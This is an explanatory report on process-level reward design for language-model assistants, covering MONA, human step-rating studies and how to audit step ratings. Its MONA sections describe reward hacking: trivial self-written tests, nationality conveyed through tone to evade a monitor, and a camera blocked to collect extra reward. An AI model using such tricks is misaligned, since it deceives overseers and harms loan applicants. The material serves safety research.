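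The fifth row suggests that a trainer can break the tie without any step labels. Its reward model was trained only on final answers, yet the model's predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. However, the improvement over the third row, from 12.4% to 5.5%, depends on mistakes that only one of the two people noticed. When only mistakes that both noticed are counted, the rate rose slightly, from 2.1% to 2.6%.

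About six months later, OpenAI used harder problems and many more step labels, and found a clearer benefit from them. Its process-trained reward model outperformed its outcome-trained one by a wider margin as the number of candidate solutions grew. But Uesato and colleagues expected the two kinds of feedback to agree more closely in maths than elsewhere, because a wrong step in maths usually leads to a wrong answer. When the outcome is a user's reported satisfaction, for example, training on outcomes will encourage manipulation if manipulation raises that satisfaction.

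OpenAI claims that step rewards train models to produce reasoning people endorse. That is reasonable for the written steps if the labels are good, but as Uesato and colleagues point out, those steps don't necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning. Rewarding steps for how they look can make them a less reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

### Limiting how far ahead training looks

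Uesato and colleagues trained with their PRM one step at a time. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest score and continued from there, so a step received no credit for what it made possible later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", made the same restriction the basis of a safety method.

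MONA is a defence against reward hacking (raising the measured reward without doing what the designers wanted) that takes several steps. Each step may look harmless to an overseer who can't see how the steps work together. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model chooses each action to maximise the expected return, which includes all later rewards. Under MONA, it maximises only the reward for the current action:

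$$r^I_t + r^A_t$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is the overseer's approval, which reflects how much the overseer thinks the action will help with the rest of the task, judged without seeing what it leads to. Ignoring later rewards made the tool-selection agents of Wu and colleagues short-sighted. In MONA, the approval supplies the missing foresight, so the model plans ahead only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

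Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A correct set of tests earns 0.1 points, and the program earns the fraction of tests it passes. If the program would pass 60% of a thorough set and all of a trivial set, the model earns 0.7 in total with the thorough set and 1.1 with the trivial one, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. Under MONA, either set earns 0.1 when the model writes it, and the program's later score doesn't count towards that choice. The model then has no reason to prefer either set unless the overseer rewards thoroughness.

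Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about incentives. An ordinary agent can gain by controlling any later state or reward, whereas a MONA agent can gain only by controlling the immediate result of its action and the reward for it. The MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about that action. The theorem also doesn't rule out a multi-step hack that the agent finds by accident because the first step happened to earn approval.

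They also prove that if the approval equals the highest future reward the agent could obtain, MONA's policy is optimal for the original reward. If the original reward has a loophole, that policy will exploit it. MONA therefore changes the optimum only if the overseer's approval differs from an accurate forecast of the original reward.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods. The first was a larger version of the programming example, with 1,149 problems and ten training runs per method. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests and then a program. Another copy of the model judged whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem.

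After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it repeated one test ten times with an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. However, Farquhar and colleagues had prompted the model to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

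In the second environment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality. It then approved or rejected the loan using only its summary. Each right decision earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 1 point. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time, while nationality indicated it every time. The best possible average score without using nationality was therefore $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

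The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the ordinarily trained model scored higher. Both almost completely avoided penalties from a monitor that looked for references to nationality. But when the experimenters changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The ordinary model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to use that tone in its decision.

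The experimenters then based the approval on results. A fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision became the approval. Hacking returned, even though each step was still trained only on its immediate reward, because the summaries again conveyed nationality through their tone. Using a fixed model to estimate the chance of success is a common way to produce step labels, but using those estimates as the approval defeats the purpose of MONA.

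The third environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected this. Each box in the hole earned 1 point and each move lost 0.01 points, so the agent could score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. In another test, retraining with MONA made an agent that always cheated behave as intended, so the method does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

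A follow-up preprint, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), reports from the released data that the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did. The MONA agent's approval was calculated from the intended behaviour. When a learned model supplied the approval instead, the best agent still never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with calculated approval. The preprint attributes this drop to insufficient optimisation in small pilot runs. An agent that rarely completes the task also has few opportunities to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

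### What limited foresight costs

MONA usually earns less measured reward than ordinary training because it doesn't maximise the total. Whether its results are worse depends on how accurate the measure is. Its results were better in the programming task, and in the loan task it lost only the points that depended on nationality. But if the measure is accurate, MONA can rule out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it.

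The loss in performance therefore depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. The safest rule is to approve an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally, but this excludes plans that only the agent could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers should often predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues. A more powerful forecaster could let the overseer approve a wider range of plans, but it might also lead the overseer to reward a hack. In the loan task, for example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward without telling the overseer why.

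MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, a model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough to evaluate accurately. The tests with language models had only two steps per episode, so they are little guide to how much performance an assistant that takes dozens of steps would lose. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for systems at the time and recommended better monitoring instead. They made an exception for safety properties where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

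### Permission, sources and privacy

Assistants often have to follow standards even when breaking them would produce an equally good or better result. Suppose a travel assistant can either ask permission to read a user's email or read it without asking. On a routine trip, it produces a valid itinerary 90% of the time if it asks and 95% if it doesn't. On a difficult trip, the figures are 40% and 80%, perhaps because many users refuse or don't reply. The table shows the expected return for each choice, with the higher one in bold.

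| Reward or rule | Routine: ask | Routine: don't ask | Difficult: ask | Difficult: don't ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.90 | **0.95** | 0.40 | **0.80** |
| 0.2 added for asking | **1.10** | 0.95 | 0.60 | **0.80** |
| 0.2 deducted for not asking | **0.90** | 0.75 | 0.40 | **0.60** |
| No outcome reward after a violation | **0.90** | 0 | **0.40** | 0 |
| The same, but the checker catches only 40% of violations | **0.90** | 0.57 | 0.40 | **0.48** |
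| Email locked until the user agrees | **0.90** | Impossible | **0.40** | Impossible |

Adding a reward and deducting a penalty create the same gap between the two choices, so in both cases the assistant breaks the rule when doing so gains more than 0.2 points, as it does on the difficult trip. The assistant may also be able to collect a reward repeatedly. Five requests would earn 1 point, so on a routine trip the assistant would gain by asking five times even if this annoyed half the users enough that they left.

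Gating the outcome reward means giving it only if the assistant followed the rule. If the checker is perfect, breaking the rule then earns nothing, however much it improves the itinerary, but an imperfect checker can still leave violations worthwhile. On the difficult trip, the checker has to catch at least half of the violations for asking to earn at least as much reward on average as breaking the rule. Under a gate, an assistant that follows the rule and fails gets the same reward as one that reads the email and fails, so the trainer would also need a penalty to discourage the second.

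A constraint sets a limit on violations instead of a price:

$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_\pi(\text{violation}) \le \delta$$

During training, developers can approximate this by raising the penalty until the violation rate falls to the limit $\delta$. An average limit of 1% may still be unsuitable for privacy, because the best policy would concentrate violations in the cases where they add the most reward. For a strict rule, developers can enforce it outside the model, for example by locking the email tool until the user agrees. The assistant then can't break the rule through that tool, whatever the reward.

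Locks suit permission because software can check whether the user has agreed. They don't suit citations, whose quality is a matter of degree. Uesato and colleagues note that users find it hard to rely on even a correct answer without seeing its sources, so citations are useful even when they don't improve accuracy. Rewarding each citation would encourage padding, much as rewarding recall did in the critiques that Wang and colleagues studied. A gate could require a suitable source for every factual claim, although the model might then make fewer claims.

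Citations also appear in the finished answer, so a developer can include them in the outcome score. Yi and Song's outcome score for research questions covered evidence and citations. They measured behaviours such as checking and revising separately, without rewarding them. Leaving a behaviour unrewarded makes sense if it matters only when it improves the result. This doesn't work for permission, because an itinerary looks the same whether or not the user agreed to share the email.

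Privacy is harder to enforce than permission because information can leak indirectly. In the loan task, the model could not see the original application when it made its decision, and it was penalised for mentioning nationality. Ordinary training still led it to pass that information on through the tone of its summary. A larger penalty or a gate based on the same monitor would not have helped, because the monitor detected almost nothing to penalise.

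In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention nationality, but continued to convey it through tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, so the lack of mentions in its summaries was not evidence that the penalty worked. They advise against training a model on a monitor's score together with all its later rewards unless the developer can tolerate hidden signals of this kind.

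## What do people's step ratings measure?

A person who clicks thumbs-up on an assistant's turn could mean several things. The trainer has to turn the click into a number, and the right way to use that number depends on what the person meant.

Suppose a user wants a hotel near a friend's wedding but has forgotten the venue. The invitation is in the user's email, which the assistant can search. The assistant asks, "May I look for the invitation in your email?" The user agrees, and the assistant finds the venue and books a room nearby. A rater then scores the turn in which the assistant asked permission.

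As on the routine trip earlier, the booking succeeds 90% of the time if the assistant asks and 95% of the time if it searches without asking. At this point in training, it searches without asking 80% of the time, so its overall chance of success is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.90 = 0.94$.

| What the rater means | Question the rater answers | Score for asking |
|---|---|---|
| An amount of reward | What was this turn worth to the user in itself? | −0.02, for a small interruption |
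| The state's prospects | How likely is a good booking from here? | 0.90 |
| An improvement | How much better is this than what the assistant usually does here? | 0.90 − 0.94 = −0.04 |
| Approval | Should the assistant have done this, given what is likely to follow? | 1, on a scale from −1 to 1 |

All four scores are honest, and two of them are negative. The improvement score is negative because the rater counts only the booking. A rater who also counts an unauthorised search as a harm of 0.3 would value searching without asking at 0.65 and the assistant's usual behaviour at 0.70, so asking would be an improvement of 0.20. Raters can therefore disagree about what matters as well as what the scale means.

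The improvement score also changes during training. Once the assistant always asks, asking is no better than usual and scores zero, even though the turn and its effect on the user have not changed.

### Training a virtual dog

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people use rewards as incentives or as messages. Thirty-nine people trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The dogs were supposed to follow a path up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, without stepping on the four garden tiles. Each participant watched 24 dogs make one move each, covering every possible move. They responded to each move on a slider that ran from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

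If a trainer praises every correct move (+0.5) and scolds every wrong one (−0.5), a dog that walks straight to the house earns 2 points. The dog can also walk up the path, turn down through the garden and return to its starting tile. Four of the six moves in this circuit are correct, because leaving the garden counts as correct, so each circuit earns 1 point. A dog that wants as many points as possible should therefore keep circling.

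The participants' actual feedback had the same flaw. The circuit earned 1.20 points on average, and 36 of the 39 participants gave it a positive total. About nine in ten also said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback, so they did not think dogs were indifferent to the total.

Ho and colleagues found that 34 of their 39 participants fell into two groups of 17. People in one group rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, which is close to approval. People in the other rated the tile where the dog ended up, so they rewarded a dog for being on the path even if it was walking away from the house. Twelve of these 17 had mentioned the house when they described the task, so most had understood the goal. The two groups used the same slider under the same instructions to rate different things, and averaging their scores would hide this. Only one participant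 gave feedback suited to a learner that maximises its total reward.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reported these data again with several new experiments. One tested whether the mixture of treats and praise had confused people. In that experiment, 36 of 40 participants with a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) created at least one rewarding loop, as did 35 of 40 with a purely verbal scale.

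People might still correct their feedback once they see a learner exploiting it. To test this, the researchers had 180 people train dogs that actually learned, each using one of six algorithms. Four of the algorithms maximised total reward, and the other two treated each response as evidence about which move the trainer wanted.

Participants taught all six dogs to stay on the path, but only the two that interpreted feedback as evidence reliably learned to enter the house. The others tended to walk back and forth collecting rewards. Participants did not reduce the rewards for these dogs, and they gave slightly more to reward-maximising dogs that planned ahead than to those that learned by trial and error. Simulated trainers that mainly rewarded arriving at the house succeeded with all six algorithms, so the task was teachable. A second experiment, with another 180 people and dogs that never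 moved at random, had much the same result.

This is strong evidence that people don't naturally design rewards for a learner that adds them up, and that they don't start doing so after watching the learner fail. Punishment seems to work similarly. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) report in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to be as effective as a harmful one.

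### How far ahead the learner should look

If a rating is a judgement of the latest action, a learner may do best by considering only the next rating. Knox and Stone tested this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* by varying the discount factor $\gamma$. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ chooses the action with the highest predicted rating, while an agent with $\gamma = 1$ chooses the action that leads to the highest sum of ratings.

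Their first test used 19 models of human feedback, each fitted to one person's ratings of a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. New agents then trained on the ratings these models predicted. With $\gamma = 1$, the agents for all 19 models failed to reach the top within 400 moves, the worst possible result. Yet for every model, they collected more predicted reward per attempt than agents trained with $\gamma = 0$.

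The people who gave these ratings had trained agents with $\gamma = 0$, and they might have rated a far-sighted agent differently. So in a second test, 42 people trained a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 cells, with the discount factor fixed before they started. The robots became less successful as $\gamma$ rose. After training, 35 of the 42 fitted models contained at least one loop with a positive total. There were only 7 to 10 people for each discount factor, but the difference between $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$ was too large to attribute to chance.

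These trainers gave rewards more readily than punishments, which is part of the trouble. In two earlier experiments that Knox and Stone reviewed, 45 of 46 people gave more reward than punishment, including eight whose Tetris programs couldn't clear ten lines in a game. People adapted somewhat in the grid test, where most trainers of the most far-sighted robots gave more punishment than reward, but this usually wasn't enough to remove every loop.

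These results differ from those of Wu and colleagues' tool-selection experiment, where agents were short-sighted at $\gamma = 0$ and close to optimal at $\gamma = 1$, because the scores meant different things. In the tool-selection task, a score measured the confidence gained from a single call, so an agent had to add later gains to see the value of a plan. A person who praises a dog for stepping towards the house has already considered where the step leads, so a learner that also adds later praise counts the future twice. The right discount therefore depends on how much foresight the raters have already put into their ratings, an idea that MONA also relies on.

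When an agent looks only one rating ahead, the trainer has to teach it every move and can't simply teach the goal. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found a way for far-sighted agents to learn from people. When an agent reached its goal, they returned it to the start and let later rewards continue to count, so reaching the goal no longer ended its rewards. Performance was then generally high for every discount factor below 1. They also found evidence that trainers could teach the far-sighted agents where the goal was, which helps when the usual route is blocked. This method would be hard to apply to a language model's answer, which has a definite end, but it might suit an assistant that works for one user through a long series of tasks.

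### Ratings that depend on the learner

In 2017, MacGlashan and colleagues showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that people may rate the same decision positively or negatively depending on how the learner currently behaves, as the improvement reading implies. They therefore designed an algorithm that treats each rating as an advantage and used it to teach a physical robot several behaviours.

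The dog experiments fit this only partly. In one, Ho and colleagues had 41 people train a dog that appeared to learn and then behaved perfectly for seven days. People's reward for a correct step should have fallen to about zero if they were rating improvement alone, and stayed the same if they were giving a fixed amount. The reward fell steadily but was still about 0.4 after the seven days. People may have been mixing the two, or deliberately weaning the dog off rewards, as Ho and colleagues suggest.

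Because of this drift, ratings collected months apart may not be comparable. Raters might give a polite request for permission a high score when the assistant rarely makes one, but a middling score once such requests are routine. A PRM trained on the pooled data would learn an average of the two scores, which might not suit either version of the assistant.

People may also judge behaviour against the best that was possible. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed this in 2022 in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, which concerns people's choices between two short segments of behaviour. Reward learning usually assumes that people prefer the segment with the higher sum of rewards. The alternative is that they prefer the one with less regret, meaning the one that falls less short of the best available behaviour. With no discount and no randomness,

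$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

where $V^*$ is the expected return under the best possible policy.

Suppose an assistant looks for a hotel in two conversations. In the first, it finds one worth 0.8 points but could have found one worth 1.0. In the second, it finds the only free room in town, worth 0.5. The first conversation has the higher reward but also the higher regret, 0.2 compared with zero. A rater who wants to credit good work would choose the second. In a simple simulated delivery task, the regret model predicted people's preferences better than the sum of rewards did.

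A trainer who doesn't know this may fit a reward model on the assumption that people compare sums of rewards. In a 2023 follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox and colleagues argue that the fitted scores then approximate the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action in every state and negative for any other. Using these scores as rewards does little harm if they are accurate, because over a text response they add up to the return minus a constant, as progress scores do. But the zero point has to be right. If the best step at each point scores 0.05 instead of 0, a response with twenty such steps gains a full point over one that stops at once.

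All of these experiments used grids, simple games or robots, and none involved a language model, so their numbers won't transfer to ratings of a 30-turn conversation. The finding that people using the same scale can be rating different things probably will transfer, because it isn't specific to training dogs.

### What raters of text were told to do

People who label text usually work from more detailed instructions than the dog trainers had. OpenAI's raters for PRM800K marked each step of a maths solution as positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous. Ambiguous steps included those that were subtly misleading and those that were technically valid but poor suggestions.

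Judging whether a valid step is a poor suggestion comes closest to giving approval, because the rater needs some idea of where the step leads. Correctness concerns the step alone. The definitions don't require raters to forecast the final answer or compare the step with the model's usual work, and raters could apply them without knowing how the solution ended. OpenAI had trained the language model to write one step per line, so the model's line breaks set the step boundaries.

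Two of the rules affect rewards built from these labels. The labels used for training stop at the first incorrect step, so a PRM gets no human guidance on how to score a solution in which the model makes a mistake, notices it and recovers. OpenAI also left open whether to count neutral steps as good or bad. Counting them as good lets a model pad its solution with true but useless statements without losing reward, while counting them as bad penalizes the model for trying an approach that doesn't work out.

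Long answers to open questions don't divide naturally into steps the way an algebra solution divides into lines. For *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Zeqiu Wu and colleagues had raters read finished answers, mark passages that were irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent or factually wrong, and note missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each group of faults and combined the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Because the raters had only identified the faults, the researchers chose how many points each kind was worth.

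In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) showed raters two complete long answers to the same question and asked them to highlight anything they liked or disliked. Raters chose where each highlight began and ended, and could mark the same words as both liked and disliked. The instructions told them to imagine directing someone else's attention to the passage. Raters gave their reasons by ticking boxes.

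The boxes cover more than one of the four readings. A rater could like a passage because "it states a useful fact", which is close to an amount of reward, or because it led smoothly towards the answer, which is closer to progress. Others could dislike a passage because it ignored the instructions or because they disagreed with it. Without the boxes, these highlights would all look the same.

| Feedback | What raters judged | Who set the boundaries | Did raters have the ending? |
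|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Whether a step was correct and reasonable | The model, by starting a new line | The definitions didn't require it |
| Zeqiu Wu and colleagues | Which faults a passage had | Raters | Yes |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | What they liked or disliked, and why | Raters | Yes |

Knowing how a conversation ended can change how a rater scores a step. In the wedding example, asking for permission leads to a booking 90% of the time. A rater who has read a conversation where the user never replied might mark the question down, even though it was just as sensible as in the conversations that went well. Such ratings partly repeat the outcome score. They also can't supply the approval MONA needs, because its overseer must judge an action before seeing what it leads to.

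Letting raters choose the boundaries makes their marks hard to compare. Four people in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues annotated the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which answer was better, but hardly at all on exact spans and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this isn't real disagreement, since nobody had to mark every fault and a rater might readily endorse another's marks. That is a fair defence of how they used the data, but it would not hold for step rewards, because a trainer who scores unmarked text as zero would be treating any fault the rater didn't highlight as acceptable.

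The marks were also mostly negative. Across 277 answers, raters highlighted 1,303 passages they disliked and 145 they liked. If each like counted as 1 point and each dislike as −1, the average answer would total −4.2 and a blank answer would score zero, so a model trained to maximize the total could learn to write nothing. Feedback from the people who trained the Tetris programs and the hill-climbing car leaned positive, and summing that kind of feedback can teach a learner never to finish.

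CH-Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by not using the marks as rewards. They had the model rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, then trained it to prefer each version to the one before. This requires knowing what was wrong with a passage, but not how many points to deduct for it. In human comparisons, the resulting model had an Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses, as in chess) of 1,634, compared with 1,465 for a model trained on ordinary choices between two answers. The interval for that difference barely excluded zero. Highlighting added only 9% to the time raters needed to compare two answers.

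### What feedback can never reveal

Even if all raters mean the same thing and never make mistakes, their feedback may be consistent with many different rewards. In the usual model of a choice between two responses to one prompt, the probability of preferring $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Rewards of 2 and 1 predict that people will choose the first response 73% of the time, and so do rewards of 102 and 101. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that such data can therefore identify only differences in reward. Collecting more of the same choices doesn't help.

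The missing constant is harmless for finished responses because it raises every response to the prompt by the same amount. Whether it is harmless for steps depends on what the raters compared.

| Feedback | Change in reward that it can't detect | When the change matters |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between finished responses to one prompt | Moving points between steps without changing any response's total | When the trainer credits each step only with its own score |
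| Choices between excerpts with the same number of steps | Adding the same amount to every step | When responses differ in length |
| Choices between next steps after the same text | Adding any amount that depends only on the preceding text | When the trainer sums the step scores |
| Thumbs up or down on single steps | Making any good step count for more, or any bad one for less | When good steps can compensate for bad ones, or for a bad outcome |

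The third row is the least obvious. Suppose raters compare possible first turns in the wedding conversation and prefer asking for permission, and the fitted scores are 0.2 for asking and 0 for searching without permission. Other raters compare the possible second turns after asking, and others compare those after an unauthorised search, but nobody compares a turn from one branch with a turn from the other. The best second turn could therefore score 0 after asking and 0.5 after searching, and the scores would still fit every choice the raters made.

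If the trainer adds up the scores, asking totals 0.2 and searching without permission totals 0.5, so the model learns to search the email without asking, even though every rater who considered the question preferred asking. If each turn gets credit only for its own score, the hidden 0.5 has no effect and the model learns to ask.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, the 2022 paper that extended the policy invariance theorem, generalises this point. It works out which changes to the reward would leave the data from each source exactly the same, and which would leave the result of each use of the reward the same. The data are good enough for a given use if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same. The same ratings can therefore be sufficient for one training method and inadequate for another.

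Step ratings can also become inadequate when the world changes. Suppose one booking site succeeds 90% of the time and another 85%, and raters who think in terms of expected success score the second site 0.05 lower. The second site then improves to 95%. A reward for successful bookings would now be higher on average for the second site, but the old step scores are still higher for the first. From the old ratings alone, the developer can't tell whether people objected to the second site's failures or to something else, such as how it handles their data. To find out, the developer would have to ask the raters for their reasons or collect new ratings after the site improved.

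## What does an audit of step ratings on open-ended assistant tasks require?

An audit of step ratings should find out whether adding them to the reward changes which behaviour is optimal, and whether the developer wanted that change. The auditor can check final answers to maths problems against a key, but assistant tasks often have no key. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) calls a behaviour open-ended if nobody can verify it cheaply and automatically, and if many different answers would be satisfactory. Planning a weekend away meets both conditions.

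It is also unclear where a step begins and what makes it good. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained assistants to write documents, tutor students in maths and give medical advice in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*. They note that the quality of a single turn is often ambiguous. A document has no single correct version, but they scored each draft by how closely its wording overlapped with one target document, so an equally good draft in different words would score lower.

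As of October 2026, there appears to be no published audit of exactly this kind, but recent papers supply most of the parts.

### An independent judgement of the outcome

Someone other than the step raters has to judge the outcome, without seeing the step ratings. Otherwise the same bias can affect both the step ratings and the outcome score and go unnoticed. Suppose two itineraries are equally good, but one took five extra turns. A rater who likes thoroughness might give each extra turn 0.4 points and also raise the longer one's overall score from 7 to 8 out of 10. The two itineraries no longer have equal outcome scores, so the audit drops the comparison that would have revealed the bias.

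The same applies to automated scorers. Yi and Song used the same procedure to score their controller in training and in testing, so a controller that had learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes would have improved on both. This risk was smaller on their coding tasks, because unit tests decided most of the correctness score.

Even independent judges often disagree. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, the four raters reached a kappa of 0.47 when choosing the better of two long answers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An auditor should therefore use several judges for each response and treat small differences between scores as ties.

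### Fixed steps and recorded settings

The auditor also has to fix the step boundaries before rating begins. If the assistant can set them, the number of steps partly reflects its formatting. In a conversation, software can start a new step at each assistant message or tool call. This suits the turn-level method of Wang and colleagues, whose turn scores settled into a stable ranking much sooner in training than their token scores did. Within a long answer, each step could be a factual claim. Prasad and colleagues trained a small classifier to find such claims, so the boundaries didn't depend on the model's line breaks.

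A simple test is to divide the same conversations into smaller steps and have people rate them again. If the total for a six-turn conversation rises from 3.0 to 5.4 when raters score each half-turn, the smaller steps alone added 2.4 points.

The auditor also can't determine the ratings' effect without knowing how the trainer uses them. The record has to include the combining rule, the weight $\lambda$, the discount, the normalisation and the strength $\beta$ of the KL penalty. The same ratings have a larger effect when $\lambda$ is larger or $\beta$ is smaller.

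Normalisation and credit assignment can matter just as much. One version of Wang and colleagues' method divides the outcome reward among the turns, so the turn rewards add up to the outcome. But in their formulas for GRPO and a related algorithm, RLOO, each turn gets credit only for its own share. Suppose asking about dates leads to an outcome reward of 0.9 and guessing them leads to 0.5. If the question gets 20% of the first reward and the guess gets 60% of the second, the question gets 0.18 and the guess gets 0.30, so training on the first turn favours guessing. If the first turn also got credit for the later turns' shares, it would get 0.9 for asking and 0.5 for guessing, and training would favour asking.

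### Which responses to rate, and how often

Total step scores can differ between prompts without affecting the optimal policy, so the auditor needs to compare several responses to the same prompt. The auditor can collect these with simulated users, since real users can't have the same conversation eight times. Wang and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter language model to play the user, and gave it a goal that the assistant couldn't see. The results of such an audit apply to simulated users, so the auditor would also need to check a sample with real ones.

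Some of the responses should come from a model already trained on the ratings. The original model may almost never repeat a question five times, so its responses would not show how raters score that behaviour.

Repeat ratings show how much of the variation in the totals is noise. Suppose the totals have a variance of 1.0 among responses to the same prompt with the same outcome. A second group of raters scores the same responses, and the covariance between the two sets of totals is 0.6. About 0.6 of the variance comes from differences between responses that both groups recognise, and 0.4 comes from the raters. With only one set of ratings, the auditor could mistake all the variance for real differences. A covariance near zero would suggest that the totals are equal on average across responses, but the ratings would also be useless as guidance.

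Before looking at any results, the developer should write down which changes are wanted. For example, the developer might want the assistant to ask before opening private email, even if the itinerary is slightly worse, but not to summarise the user's request at every turn. Otherwise, almost any result can look intentional afterwards. A pilot study can help with the wording. CH-Wang and colleagues had three people explain in their own words what they liked or disliked about 100 answers, then turned the explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. If raters tick reasons like these, the auditor can later separate points given for asking permission from points given for thoroughness.

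A developer that trains models has the resources for all this. The raters in that study took 455 seconds to mark up and compare a pair of answers, and 419 seconds just to choose the better one. At those speeds, marking 1,600 responses in 800 pairs would take about 101 hours. Marking a quarter of them again would take another 25 hours, and a separate group would need 93 hours to judge the outcomes. Long conversations would take longer.

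### Comparing totals without training

The first part of the audit needs no training run. The auditor takes responses to the same prompt that the judges consider equal in outcome and compares their total step scores. A regression can then estimate what each extra step is worth:

$$S_{ij} = a_i + b\,n_{ij} + c\,\ell_{ij} + d\,R_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the total step score of response $j$ to prompt $i$, $n_{ij}$ is its number of steps, $\ell_{ij}$ is its length in words and $R_{ij}$ is its outcome score. The constant $a_i$ for each prompt removes differences between prompts, and $e_{ij}$ is what the other terms don't explain. The slope $b$ estimates how much one more step adds to the total at the same length and outcome score. If longer responses nearly always have more steps, the auditor can't separate $b$ from the length slope $c$ and should report their combined effect.

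Suppose an auditor tests a travel assistant on 200 prompts, with 8 responses to each. Four come from the reference model and four from a model trained on the ratings. The regression finds that each extra step adds 0.4 points at equal outcome, and length has no separate effect. The trainer uses $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, so each extra step multiplies the odds of a response in the optimal policy by

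$$\exp\!\left(\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.05}\right) = \exp(0.8) \approx 2.2$$

For five extra steps, the factor is $\exp(4)$, or about 55. If a response with five extra steps was a tenth as likely as the short version, it would become more than five times as likely as the short version, with no improvement in the outcome.

The auditor can check this without a regression by taking two pairs of responses to each prompt, 400 pairs in all. The two responses in a pair have equal outcomes but different numbers of steps. If steps had no effect on the total, the longer response would have the higher total in about half of the pairs. The standard error of a share near one half is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/400}$, or 2.5 percentage points, so a share from about 45% to 55% would be consistent with no effect, but a share of 72% would not.

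This calculation treats the pairs as independent, but two pairs from the same prompt may share its peculiarities. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, applies the standard correction to repeated attempts from one starting point. If $W$ attempts have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they are worth

$$W_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W}{1 + (W-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.2$, the 400 pairs are worth about 333, and the standard error rises to 2.7 points. The 1,600 responses are worth about 667. Using 400 prompts with 4 responses each would raise this to 1,000 for the same number of ratings, while 100 prompts with 16 responses each would reduce it to 400. However many responses the auditor collects for one prompt, they are never worth more than $1/\rho$, or five.

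### Separating wanted from unwanted changes

An average of 0.4 points per extra step may combine very different kinds of step. Suppose a third of the extra steps are requests for permission, worth 0.9 points each, and the rest are summaries of what the user has already said, worth 0.15 each. The average is still 0.4, but a permission request multiplies the odds by about 6 and a summary by about 1.35. The developer wanted only the first of these increases.

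Lowering $\lambda$ would weaken both effects. To keep the factor for a summary below 1.05, the developer would have to cut $\lambda$ to about 0.016, which would also reduce the factor for a permission request to 1.34. The developer would do better to stop giving points for summaries. The auditor should also check whether a second request for the same permission earns another 0.9 points, because the developer wanted the assistant to ask once.

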